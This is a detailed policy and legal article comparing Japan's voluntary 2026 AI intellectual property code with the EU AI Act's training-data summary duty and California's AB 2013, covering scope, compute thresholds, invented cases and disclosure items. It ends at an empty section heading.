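# Japan's 2026 AI intellectual property code compared with EU and California training-data transparency rules

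## What the three sets of rules are and where they came from

Japan, the European Union and California each have training-data transparency rules, under which companies that build generative AI (models that produce text, images, music or computer code) tell the public what material they trained it on. Japan's rules are a voluntary code from August 2026, the EU's are part of its AI Act, and California's are a state law known by its bill number, AB 2013. Much of the pressure for such rules came from rights holders, meaning people and firms that own copyright or another legal right in a work. They want to know whether a company trained its model on their work.

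Outsiders can rarely find out what a model was trained on. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well, and the company ships those numbers without a list of sources. An output that resembles someone's drawing is some evidence, but the resemblance could come from a copy on another site or from many similar drawings.

Publishers also can't tell from visits to their websites how AI companies use their articles, which makes it hard to negotiate a licence. Japan's newspaper publishers' association told a government hearing in April 2026 that some AI companies ignored its members' blocking instructions, hid the names of their collecting programs, or got the articles through another firm (minutes in Cabinet Office, *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第11回）*, 2026).

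At the same hearing, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for makers of business software, argued that the question has no good answer because a model doesn't store its training data, so nobody can trace an output back to a single web address. This is a fair point about outputs, but a weaker one about whether a company collected a given site, since the company can check its own records without examining the model. Okada, a lawyer on the government's panel, pressed BSA on whether it meant "impossible" or only "difficult".

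### What goes into a model

Training data is the text, images, sound or code that a model learns from. Much of it comes from crawlers, which are programs that automatically visit web pages and copy their content. A crawler normally identifies itself to a site by a name, called its "user agent". Some companies run their own crawlers and some use content gathered by another firm's crawler, so a site that blocks a company's crawler can still end up in that company's training data.

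Website owners usually block crawlers with robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may and may not collect. The file is a request that a crawler's operator can ignore. To block a particular crawler, the owner also has to know its name, which is why crawler names matter so much in the disclosure debate.

Companies also use ready-made datasets. Anyone can download public datasets, which are often built by crawling. Licensed datasets come from a rights holder or broker under a contract whose terms are usually private.

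Synthetic data is training data produced by an AI model. It complicates the question of whether a rights holder's work was used in training, because the work may have been in the training data of the model that produced the synthetic data, and so may have influenced the new model indirectly.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means giving a model documents to use while it answers, without training it on them. AI search services work this way, so they can summarise a newspaper article even if their models were never trained on it.

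### What copyright law lets companies do

A rights holder who learns that a company used their work still needs to know whether the law allowed it. The three legal systems differ on this, so a disclosure is useful for different things in each.

Japan's rules are the most permissive of the three. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act lets anyone use a work without permission, provided the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it nor to let others enjoy them. This generally covers copying novels to extract statistical patterns, but not copying a novel to read it. The law firm Abe, Ikubo & Katayama, in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), notes that the exception covers commercial use, gives rights holders no way to opt out and does not require lawful access to the work. The exception does not apply if a company also intends the work to be enjoyed, for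 instance when it trains a model further so that the model will reproduce the creative expression of particular works.

Under a proviso, Article 30-4 does not apply where the use would "unreasonably prejudice" the copyright owner's interests. The clearest case is when a company scrapes, instead of buying, a database that its owner sells for data analysis. A robots.txt file has no legal force of its own, but evading one that protects such a database may count against the company. Whether the proviso covers ordinary news articles on the open web is disputed. The Yomiuri newspaper group has sued the AI search company Perplexity, and the Asahi and the Nikkei have filed a joint suit against it. Those cases may produce the first rulings.

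So when a Japanese rights holder discovers that a company trained on a work, the training was usually lawful. The discovery is more useful in a dispute about outputs, where the rights holder must show that the output is similar to the work and that whoever made it relied on the work. According to Chambers, if the work was in the training data, reliance is ordinarily presumed, though the defendant can rebut this. Japan has no broad US-style discovery (the procedure by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents), and the tools it does have are mostly available only after a suit begins.

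EU law lets rights holders opt out of text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material. Under the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market, a company may copy works for this purpose, including commercially, if it has lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out by reserving the right. For material on the web, the reservation must be machine-readable, and many publishers use robots.txt to make it. Research organisations have a separate exception without an opt-out. Under the general exception, a rights holder wants to know whether the company collected a site after the owner had opted out.

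The United States has no copyright exception specifically for data mining. Companies rely on fair use, which courts decide by weighing four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Three trial-court rulings from 2025 show how much the outcome depends on the facts. In February, a judge rejected fair use for a company that had trained a legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' material. In June, another judge held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Two days later, a third judge ruled for Meta on the evidence before him, but warned that training could often be unlawful if the outputs flood the market for the originals. None of these rulings binds other trial judges, but they make it useful to know where a company got its copies as well as which works it copied.

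### The three instruments

The Japanese code is a set of guidelines with no legal force. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026) reported its adoption on 25 August 2026, and the Cabinet Office's Intellectual Property Strategy Promotion Office is responsible for it. According to the Cabinet Office's provisional English translation, *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, the code aims to balance progress in generative AI against the protection of intellectual property, so that both rights holders and users have a safe environment. Under the first of its three principles, a company publishes an outline of its models, its training data and its measures to protect intellectual property. Under the second, it answers questions about particular web addresses from people who are in or preparing legal proceedings. Under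 the third, it answers such questions from users worried about something they have generated.

The code invokes the "spirit" of Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, which sets broad aims for AI policy. The Act has no penalties, although Nippon.com ran the headline *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* on 27 November 2026.

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act legally requires providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products) to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the Act in 2024, and the duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must use the template that the European Commission issued on 24 July 2025. According to the Act's preamble, the summary is meant to help people with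 legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise and enforce their rights. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, oversees compliance, and providers that don't comply can be fined.

AB 2013 is also a statute. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin wrote the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI must post documentation about their training data on their websites, but the statute sets no penalty of its own. Irwin presented it as transparency for consumers who use AI systems, a different audience from the EU's. California could not have changed the copyright rules on training because copyright is federal law.

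### What "comply or explain" means

Unlike a statute, which binds everyone within its scope, the Japanese code is voluntary and relies on companies seeing some advantage in following it. It uses a method called comply or explain, under which a company either follows a principle or publishes its reasons for not following it. Fukui, a member of the expert panel that worked on the code, called this voluntary twice over, according to the minutes of a December 2025 meeting, the Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第10回）* (2025). A company can decline the code altogether, and a company that accepts it can still choose not to follow much of the content if it explains why.

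The method comes from corporate governance. A British committee on company boards popularised it in 1992. Stewardship codes later applied it to pension funds and other large investors, setting out how they should oversee the companies whose shares they hold. Japan has had a stewardship code since 2014.

A comply-or-explain rule works when somebody reads the explanations and can act on them. A pension fund's client who dislikes an explanation may be able to move their money, but an illustrator whose drawings are already in a training set has no such option. The Cabinet Office will publish a list of companies that have notified it, with links, but it will not review what they write or answer outsiders' inquiries. It expects the market to reward good practice. That reward is most likely to come from business customers, and one commenter in the public consultation hoped that firms would check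 these disclosures when choosing an AI supplier.

### How Japan wrote its code

The Cabinet Office's expert panel on intellectual property in the age of AI discussed the first full draft on 12 December 2025. Most members liked the content but worried about who would follow it. Fukui predicted that foreign platforms would not comply, or would do so only for show, while Japanese companies would comply and be left at a disadvantage. He argued that companies sign the EU's voluntary code of practice because it is backed by the AI Act's fines. Takenaka, another member, shared the concern about fairness but opposed copying the EU. She argued that Japan's market is shrinking and American AI companies could take their partnerships elsewhere.

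Early evidence partly supports Fukui. 春夏冬 (2026), in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず*, reported that five companies notified the government on 26 October 2026, the first day it accepted notifications. Google was one of them, and said it would not answer rights holders' questions about individual web addresses.

The public consultation ran from 26 December 2025 to 26 January 2026. The summary by the panel's secretariat, the Cabinet Office's *パブリックコメントで寄せられた主な意見* (2026), counts 2,161 comments, 99 of them from companies and other organisations. The total includes repeat submissions, and the summary does not report how many people held each view. Some commenters wanted penalties, or a ban on services whose explanations were inadequate. Others said the code would deter start-ups and expose trade secrets. Several thought a public list of companies would make a voluntary code compulsory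 in practice. BSA repeated this complaint at the April hearing.

Both companies and rights holders gained something from the revisions. The final text explicitly states that the code is not legally binding, and it extends the protection for sensitive information to matters of safety and security. It also omits a sentence from the Cabinet Office's December draft, *生成ＡＩの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（案）*, that anticipated government incentives for companies based on their conduct. BSA had objected to any link between incentives and conduct. Newspaper publishers had asked for RAG data to be covered, and the final text mentions it where the draft did not. The secretariat also dropped an exception for companies that build on open-source software after both companies and rights holders questioned it.

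The most important change for this comparison is in the opening paragraph. The draft named both stewardship codes and the transparency and copyright measures in the EU AI Act as models for the code, but the final text names only stewardship codes. The secretariat explained why on 18 August 2026, according to the minutes published as the Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026). It said that commenters had compared the code with the EU law in various ways, and that it deleted the reference to the Act to avoid misunderstanding, since the code is only soft law (guidance without legal force).

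That explanation is plausible. Some commenters had praised the draft for aligning with the EU, and others had complained that it was stricter than the AI Act, so the reference was leading people to compare a voluntary code with a legal duty. Even after the deletion, Chambers finds that the items under the first principle largely correspond to the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The big difference is that under the EU law much of the technical information goes only to authorities or to companies building on the model, whereas the Japanese code in principle calls for all of it to be public. A company could therefore meet its EU duties without doing everything the Japanese code recommends.

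The panel "broadly approved" the text that day, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* (2026), and the government adopted it a week later.

| | Binding? | In force since | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese code | No; comply or explain | Adopted 25 August 2026; notifications open since 26 October 2026 | Nobody; the Cabinet Office lists notifications without reviewing them |
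| EU summary | Yes | 2 August 2025 | The AI Office |
| AB 2013 | Yes | 1 January 2026 | The law names no agency |

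## How to tell whether a company and its model are covered

A company that operates in Japan, the EU and California has to apply a separate test for each. Japan's test depends mostly on whether the company supplies generative AI to the public, the EU's on how large and versatile the model is, and California's on whether Californians can use the system. The results often differ. For example, a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's model (trains it further on a smaller set of data) can come under the Japanese code and California's AB 2013 without having to publish a training-data summary under the EU rules.

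### Japan

The Japanese code defines generative AI broadly and sets no minimum size for the model or the company, so coverage depends almost entirely on who uses the system.

The code is for companies that supply generative AI to the public. The Cabinet Office's provisional English translation misleadingly describes the public as "unspecified individuals or specific groups". The Japanese wording means unspecified people or a *large number* of specified people (Okada quoted it at the panel's meeting of 18 August 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes). So a company supplies the public if it runs a chatbot that anyone can join, or if it has 50,000 named subscribers, but not if it gives a tool to six named researchers.

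The company then works out its role. A "developer" is responsible for building a generative AI system that has in substance reached the public. A "provider" offers the public a service that includes such a system. Many companies are both. Individuals as well as corporations can hold these roles, and a developer's purpose doesn't matter, so non-profits have no general exemption.

The code covers a company with no office in Japan if people in Japan can use its system or service. Because the code is voluntary, this means only that the government expects foreign companies to take part. The code has no cut-off date, so a model's age doesn't exempt it.

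These definitions exclude contractors that handle only part of the work, such as collecting data or training a model, and deliver the result to the company that hired them. They also exclude anyone who does research and development without supplying the public.

The code also excludes systems supplied only to those whose data went into them, or to a limited group they choose. For this exclusion to apply, the developer must use only its own data, or data from members of one corporate group or organisation who have agreed to the use. In the Cabinet Office's example, Corporation B obtains a licence to a general-purpose system, tailors it to Corporation C with C's data and supplies it to C. B is outside the code, and so is C, even if C offers the resulting chatbot to its own customers.

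The example applies only if the system generates content based exclusively on C's data. The drafters presumably had in mind a chatbot that answers questions from C's manuals. But the underlying model learned to write from other people's text, so a strict reader could argue that no such chatbot works exclusively from C's data.

A company that builds AI for a single industry is still covered. If Corporation E adapts a general-purpose system for one industry and sells it to several firms there, E is covered only for its own modifications. The code leaves the rest to the company behind the original system, on the assumption that it is following the principles. If that company has not accepted the code, nobody explains most of the training data.

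An industry-specific system falls outside the code if it is very unlikely to produce infringing output. The Cabinet Office gives two examples. One is a system whose output almost never contains directly perceptible creative expression from an existing work. The other is a system that almost always produces statistics, inferences or similar information for making decisions. Takenaka had asked for an exclusion along these lines to protect "physical AI" (AI that runs robots and other machines) and welcomed the result.

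Other panel members found the exclusions hard to follow. At the August meeting, Okada thought they would reassure AI companies, but he couldn't tell what a "limited circle" was. He reasoned that if it meant people who are not "the public", it should mean a small number of specified people, yet Corporation C may offer its chatbot to all its customers, however many it has. He also asked why the exclusion for low-risk output appeared only under the heading for industry-specific systems. Ueno likewise asked why, if it is right to exclude a company because its output almost never infringes, it should matter whether the company serves one industry or everybody. Tamura thought physical AI should qualify for exclusion even when it is general-purpose.

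According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, the secretariat replied that it had based the low-risk exclusion on needs raised in consultations, and that it expected companies to develop physical AI industry by industry. It feared that without the restriction, the code would cover too little and some companies would use the exclusion to avoid the code. It didn't answer Okada's question about the limited circle, but it promised an FAQ and careful explanations in individual cases.

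Ueno's argument is logically stronger, but the restriction is sensible in practice because any large chatbot company could say that its filters make infringing output extremely rare, and no official would check this under the code.

A company that releases an open model is subject to the same test as any other company, because the secretariat dropped the draft's open-source exception after both companies and rights holders objected. A company that builds its service on someone else's model, open or not, may be unable to answer a question about the original training data. In that case, under the code, it should name the model's developer.

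### The European Union

In the EU, the first question is whether the model is a general-purpose AI model. The AI Act's definition requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently. This is hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs) and it can generate language (including computer code and speech), or images or video from text.

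A common way to estimate the figure is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP,

or about seven times the threshold. Companies may use any method they like, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

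The threshold is only an indication. A model below it still counts if it is unusually versatile, and a model above it does not count if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The European Commission's examples of narrow models include those that only transcribe speech, sharpen images or generate music from prompts with lyrics. The music example is a concern for songwriters and record labels, because a company that trains only a music generator may not have to publish an EU summary, however many recordings it used. The Japanese code and AB 2013 have no such exception for narrow models.

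The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that departs from them should expect to defend its own interpretation of the Act.

The next question is whether the company has placed the model on the EU market. It has done so if it was the first to supply the model there "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. Supplying the model includes offering it as a download, through a chatbot on a website, or through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software use the model). Internal use can also count if it is essential to a product or service for outsiders or affects the rights of people in the EU. Under Article 2 of the Act, it doesn't matter where the company is based (marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

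The "provider" is the company that develops the model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. A non-EU company that sells its model only to other non-EU companies is normally still the provider if a customer builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU. The company can avoid this by clearly excluding the EU in its terms, but a customer that sells there anyway then becomes the provider and must provide a summary of training data it may never have seen.

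Open-source models are not exempt from the summary requirement. Under the Act, a company that releases a model under a free and open-source licence can skip some other duties, such as writing technical documentation for the authorities, unless the model is one of the most powerful. The European Commission explains that this exemption doesn't extend to the summary because publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about its training data. For the summary, a company therefore doesn't need to determine whether its licence is open enough to qualify.

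#### Modified models

Many companies modify existing models instead of building their own. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, measured in total FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model is in the Act's "systemic risk" class, which covers the most powerful models. A company that exceeds the threshold has to summarise only the data it used for the modification.

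A European Commission spokesperson told the technology news site The Stack that companies making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened" with all the obligations. This is reasonable for technical documentation, since a lightly modified model differs little from the original, but it works less well for copyright. A company could fine-tune a model on one novelist's complete works to imitate her, using a tiny fraction of the original compute. It would not have to publish an EU training-data summary, although she would have an unusually strong interest in knowing that her books were used. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the compute threshold.

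The one-third rule applies only to companies other than the original provider. If the original provider trains its own model further, the guidelines treat the result as the same model regardless of how much compute is added, and the provider must cover it in its summary.

#### Dates, and the 2026 amendments

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market from that date. Providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain an old model where that is impossible. They may leave gaps in the summary if information has been lost or would be disproportionately hard to recover, but they must disclose and justify the gaps.

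A version that a company launches in 2026 can still fall under the later deadline, August 2027, if the company trained it on top of a model it was already selling in July 2025. This is because the European Commission counts a model from the start of its large pre-training run, the main stage of training, and treats everything the provider later builds on that run as the same model. A rights holder who finds no summary for a recent product should first check which pre-training run it came from, although companies don't always say.

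The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not postpone the training summary. The EU's text of the regulation leaves the definition of a general-purpose model, Article 53 and the deadline for older models unchanged. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it changes only a paragraph on how officials assess codes of practice. The law firm Steptoe also concludes that the obligations for these models are not deferred, and the amended articles, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, still set the deadline for older models at 2 August 2027.

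### California

AB 2013 covers generative AI, which it defines as AI that can generate synthetic content, such as text, images, video or audio, that emulates its training data. It has no compute threshold and covers narrow models as well as versatile ones. The enacted law, the State of California's *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency* (2024), defines a "developer" as a person, partnership, corporation, or state or local government agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system or service for members of the public to use. Members of the public do not include a company's affiliates (broadly, firms in the same corporate group) or a hospital's medical staff.

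A "substantial modification" is a new version, release or other update that materially changes how the system works or how well it performs, and the statute expressly includes the results of retraining and fine-tuning. This test is much easier to meet than the EU's one-third rule, because a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal. It is also vaguer, because the statute doesn't define how large a change has to be before it is material. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks therefore has to judge each update for itself.

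The duty arises when the system becomes "publicly available to Californians for use", whether or not they pay. The statute doesn't define the phrase. A public website or app plainly qualifies, but it's less clear whether a product that a company sells only to selected businesses does. The test depends on where the users are, so a developer in Paris or Osaka is covered if Californians can use its system.

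California's Civil Code section 3111 covers systems and modifications released on or after 1 January 2022. Developers had to post documentation for these by 1 January 2026 and must now post it before each new release or substantial modification. A system released in 2021 is not covered if nobody has substantially changed it since, but a substantial update in 2023 brings it within the law's scope. The wording doesn't make clear whether a company must document a model that it released in 2023 and withdrew before 2026.

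Section 3111 in the State of California's *California Code, Civil Code* has three exemptions:

- Systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure "security and integrity". The term comes from California's privacy law and covers detecting security incidents, resisting fraud and other illegal acts, and protecting people's physical safety.
- Systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace.
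- Systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to a federal entity.

The exemptions are narrow. A general chatbot that a bank also uses to spot fraud is not exempt, because it has more than one purpose. A military system loses its exemption once the developer also offers it to a private buyer. There is no exemption for small companies, research or open-source models.

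### Four invented cases

| | Japanese code | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large chatbot developer | In scope | Owed, with a later deadline for older models | In scope |
| Small firm fine-tuning an open model for one industry | In scope for its own modifications | Normally not owed | Probably in scope if Californians can use it |
| Internal assistant | Probably outside, but the text is unclear | Normally not owed | Outside |
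| Unpaid open-weight release | In scope | Owed above the threshold, unless the release is non-commercial | In scope |

**The large chatbot developer** is an American company whose chatbot is open to the public in all three places. It released one model in 2024 and another, from a new pre-training run, in March 2026. Both took far more than 10²³ FLOP to train. In California, the company had to document the 2024 model by 1 January 2026 and the new one before its launch. In the EU, the summary for the new model is due now, but the one for the old model isn't due until August 2027. If the company had made the 2026 model by training the 2024 one further, the 2026 model's summary wouldn't be due until then either. In Japan, the company is both a developer and a provider, and the code doesn't distinguish between its old and new models. The company's California page is therefore the first place for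 an author to look for information about the 2024 model.

**The small firm** is in Osaka. It downloads the open model used in the earlier calculation, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. It fine-tunes the model on 500 million tokens of building manuals and trade articles, then sells the result as a drafting assistant to construction companies in Japan, Germany and California.

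The fine-tuning took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁸) = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A third of the original compute is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so the firm would need ten thousand times as much compute to become the model's provider under the one-third rule. Its German sales could still make it the provider if the original developer had clearly excluded the EU, so it should read the licence. Japan's code covers the firm for its modifications. The exclusion for low-risk output is unlikely to exempt it, because an assistant that drafts prose could reproduce passages from the trade articles. In California, the fine-tuning very probably counts as a substantial modification, and the remaining doubt is whether an assistant sold only to construction companies is "publicly available".

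**The internal assistant** belongs to an insurer with 5,000 employees, which fine-tuned a licensed model on its own documents and lets only its staff use it. California's law doesn't apply because the insurer didn't build the assistant for the public. In the EU, the insurer's fine-tuning is well below the one-third threshold. If the insurer had trained its own general-purpose model, an assistant that only tidies up meeting notes would probably not be covered, but one that is essential to handling customers' claims would count as on the market.

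Surprisingly, Japan's code may cover the insurer's assistant. The insurer's five thousand employees are arguably a "large number of specified people", which would make them part of the public under the code. The insurer would then need the exclusion for closed circles, which is for systems that generate content only from the group's own data. An assistant that also answers general questions doesn't fit that description. The drafters very probably didn't want notifications about office software, and I expect few insurers to send one, but the wording doesn't clearly exclude such software.

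**The unpaid open-weight release** is a text model that a university laboratory put on a public repository, where anyone can download its parameters for free. The laboratory trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, using about 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The Japanese code's research exclusion no longer applies once the laboratory supplies the model to the public. California also requires the laboratory to post documentation, even though the model is free and was built for research.

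The EU result is less certain. The model is above the threshold, and the European Commission lists uploading to a public repository as a way of placing a model on the market. But the laboratory must supply the model as part of a commercial activity, and the Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. The Commission raised its compute threshold after the consultation, partly because the earlier one had covered models that academic and non-profit groups trained purely for research. A laboratory that releases the model only for other scientists to study has a good argument that it has no obligations under the Act. If it releases the model to attract customers to a spin-off company, it should write the summary.

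## How to notify and disclose under Japan's code

A company that takes part in the Japanese code publishes its answers on its website and then notifies the government. No official approves the text, so the company must decide how much to write. The government has published sample answers, and most of them are very short.

### From acceptance to the public list

The company first decides which of the code's three principles it will follow. Principle 1 mostly requires writing a public outline of its models, data and protective measures. Principles 2 and 3 commit the company to answering outsiders' questions about particular web addresses, which takes staff and searchable records.

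A company can take part without following all three principles, as Google has done. It publishes a statement that it accepts the code, describes what it does under each principle, and gives its reasons for anything it doesn't do. The lawyer 渡邉 (2026), in *生成AI知財プリンシプル・コード*, advised companies to sort their position on each principle into one of four groups (followed, partly followed, not ready yet, not applicable) and to draft text for each.

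A company posts its statement and disclosures on its corporate website, or an equivalent site, where anyone can read them. A page behind a login doesn't qualify, as 渡邉 notes. If a company has trouble publishing on its own site, it can send the documents to the Cabinet Office, which will host them, according to 春夏冬.

In January 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, asked the Cabinet Office to let companies disclose in their existing corporate governance and securities reports instead of on a website. It argued that this would save work and keep the information in one place. The final code still calls for publication on a website. That is better for most rights holders, since an illustrator, for example, is unlikely to look for a crawler's name in a securities report.

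Next, the company emails a one-page notification form to the Cabinet Office's Intellectual Property Strategy Promotion Office, which began accepting notifications on 26 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's form has five fields:

- the name of the business
- the name of its representative
- the name and position of a contact person
- that person's phone number and email address
- the web address of the disclosures, or every address if they are on several pages.

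The form has no field for which principles the company follows, so a reader has to open the company's own page to find out.

Before listing a company, officials check that it is in business and that its acceptance is online at the address it gave. They don't compare the disclosures with the code, so a company with a nearly empty page can get onto the list as easily as one with a thorough page. The list shows the company's name, the date it notified and a link, but not its contact details, which stay private. Listing can take time, so a company's absence doesn't prove it hasn't notified.

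As a rule, the company then reviews and updates every item once a year and announces any updates. This is slow for an industry that releases new models every few months. Unlike AB 2013, the Japanese code doesn't call for an update when a company releases a new model. A company that launched a model a month after its review could leave its page unchanged for eleven months and still keep to the schedule, although a page that omitted its main model would hardly fit the purpose of Principle 1.

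Digital Minister Furukawa told reporters on 23 October that the government would follow up on the notifications and issue new versions of the code as needed, 春夏冬 reported.

### Disclosing the model and its data

The transparency half of Principle 1 covers the model, its training data, the crawlers that collected the data, and accountability. The code refers companies to a separate sheet of sample answers, the Cabinet Office's *Summary of disclosure items Specific examples*, for how much detail to give. The government published the sheet alongside the code in Japanese and provisional English, according to the National Diet Library (国立国会図書館) notice *知的財産戦略本部、生成AIの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コードを公表* (2026). The answers are only for reference, but 渡邉 told companies that this level of detail is enough.

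For **the model**, the company gives the name and version, release history, architecture, terms of use and an account of how it was trained. It also names any firm that licensed a model to it and lists the hardware and software that users need. The specimen uses a placeholder name followed by "Ver2.1", and its history gives a release date and the date of one feature change. It lists the architecture as "Transformer architecture", the neural network design behind most current chatbots. Its entry for terms of use prohibits unlawful uses and links to the full terms.

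The sample description of the training process is longer, at three sentences, but it would fit almost any large chatbot. It describes how the model learned to predict the next word from trillions of tokens and how the company then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. A novelist could not tell from it whose writing the company used.

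The company states what types of training data it used, whether it crawled the web, what private and public datasets it obtained, what data it got by other means, and whether and why it used synthetic data. The specimen lists the types as "text, images, audio, video" and marks web crawling as "conducted". In it, the private data came through a licence agreement, the public data from one named dataset, and the rest from one named data provider. The company used synthetic data to improve safety. The English specimen has fewer than 30 words, excluding headings.

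The two names are the most useful part because an author can often search a public dataset for their own work, and a publisher who knows the data provider has someone else to ask. But "conducted" doesn't show which sites the company crawled, and the specimen doesn't identify who granted the licence. Principle 1 doesn't call for a list of websites or works, or for the size of any dataset.

The data item also includes material used in RAG, which matters most to news publishers because of AI search. A company that builds an AI search service on another firm's model still controls which documents the service retrieves, so 渡邉 argues that it can't shift responsibility for those documents to the model's supplier.

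The code mentions RAG only in connection with the types of data. A search service could arguably satisfy this by answering "text", without naming a single newspaper. Companies using the English specimen sheet could also overlook RAG, because the sheet omits the reference to it that appears in the Cabinet Office's Japanese version. The English translation of the code does include it.

The company gives the purpose, name and collection period of each crawler it uses, including crawlers that belong to other firms. The sample disclosure gives an uninformative purpose, "Collect data to improve the model", but lists each crawler by name with the date it started collecting.

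A website owner can use these names in robots.txt and can also search the site's server logs (its record of visits) for them to see which pages each crawler fetched. Including other firms' crawlers helps address the newspapers' complaint that AI companies obtained articles through third parties. This method works only if crawlers identify themselves honestly and the owner has kept the logs. Even then, a visit doesn't prove that the page was used in the training data, because companies discard much of what they collect.

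Under **accountability**, the company describes how far people can trace the decisions it made while developing and running the system. In the specimen, the company keeps logs of model evaluations for a period set by its own rules, puts its chief AI officer in charge, and agrees with users and rights holders on who is responsible for what. The specimen refers to internal company regulations for how the company responds to stakeholders and keeps documents, but doesn't say what those regulations require.

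### Disclosing measures to protect rights

The other half of Principle 1 is about how the company behaves. The company reports on nine measures to protect intellectual property, some of which concern data collection and others the model's output. The measures mention paywalls, which are technical barriers that keep non-subscribers from reading an article, and C2PA, a standard for attaching a record of origin to a file.

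| Measure in the code | Government's specimen answer |
|---|---|
| An intellectual property policy and clear responsibility for it, with a yearly review and a public summary | Names the policy and the department, with links |
| Not infringing others' rights when using data | Names a checking process and points to the terms of use |
| Crawlers that respect paywalls and robots.txt, with a public policy for each user agent and notice of changes | Confirms that the crawlers comply and links to the policy |
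| Keeping training logs for a certain period | "Keep logs for the duration of use" |
| Trying to avoid pirate sites | Excludes sites after checking reports from public bodies; exchanges information with rights holders' groups |
| Technical measures to prevent infringing output, as far as possible | Has an output filter |
| Watermarks, C2PA or other marks of origin, as far as possible | Has both |
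| Telling users not to use output that they think infringes | Has a clause in the terms of use |
| A contact point for rights holders, with clear requirements and records of responses | Links to a copyright contact point and keeps records |

The company has to disclose its *status* on each measure, as 渡邉 stresses. So a company whose crawlers ignore robots.txt could arguably satisfy Principle 1 by openly admitting it. 渡邉 is more cautious and advises such a company to consider whether it also owes an explanation. It would be wise to give one, since the admission will lead people to ask why. The admission is still useful to publishers, who then know they need a stronger barrier than robots.txt.

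The specimen on crawlers covers only part of the measure. The code calls for a separate policy for each user agent because one company may run several crawlers with different rules, for example one that gathers training data and another that fetches a page when a user asks about it. A single statement that "our crawlers comply" could leave out an exception. The linked policy may supply the missing detail, but the sheet doesn't show what that policy should contain. The code also doesn't specify whom a company should notify when it changes its crawler policy. A dated entry on the policy page would take the company the least work, but publishers would have to keep checking the page.

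In the short, ambiguous specimen on training logs, "the duration of use" probably means as long as the company uses the model. If the company deletes the logs when it retires the model, someone who finds a suspicious image a year later may never get an answer. A footnote in the Cabinet Office's English text of the code cites the government's general AI guidelines for businesses, under which the retention period should take account of purposes such as establishing liability for damages. That is a good reason to keep logs for some time after a model is retired. Some companies will have no logs to keep because they collected the data so long ago, a problem 渡邉 also raises.

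The specimen is more detailed on pirate sites. The company waits for reports from public bodies, checks them and excludes the sites. It also exchanges information with rights holders' groups. This is sensible because a crawler can't easily tell a pirated comic from a licensed one. But the specimen doesn't cover what the company does about pirated copies it collected before the report arrived.

Companies should also avoid copying the Japanese specimen on infringement word for word. The code refers to the rights of *others* (他者), but the specimen refers to those of *other companies* (他社), which is pronounced the same way. Taken literally, the specimen describes a check that ignores self-employed novelists and illustrators. The English sheet has the same error.

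Participants in the public consultation disagreed about whether such short answers do any good. The Cabinet Office's summary includes the view that even this much disclosure is a real deterrent. This is plausible for answers that outsiders can test. If a company states that its crawler obeys robots.txt, any website owner can check their server logs, and a false statement could embarrass the company. Deterrence is much less plausible for an answer like "we have an output filter", because almost any filter, however weak, would make that statement true.

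Another commenter wanted a machine-readable format so that people could compare companies. The code doesn't prescribe a layout, and it expects disclosures to become standardised as companies gain practice. Companies could make comparison easier with almost no effort by copying the specimen sheet's headings. The code doesn't specify whether a company with several models should answer once for all of them or separately for each, which will make comparison harder.

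### Explaining an omission

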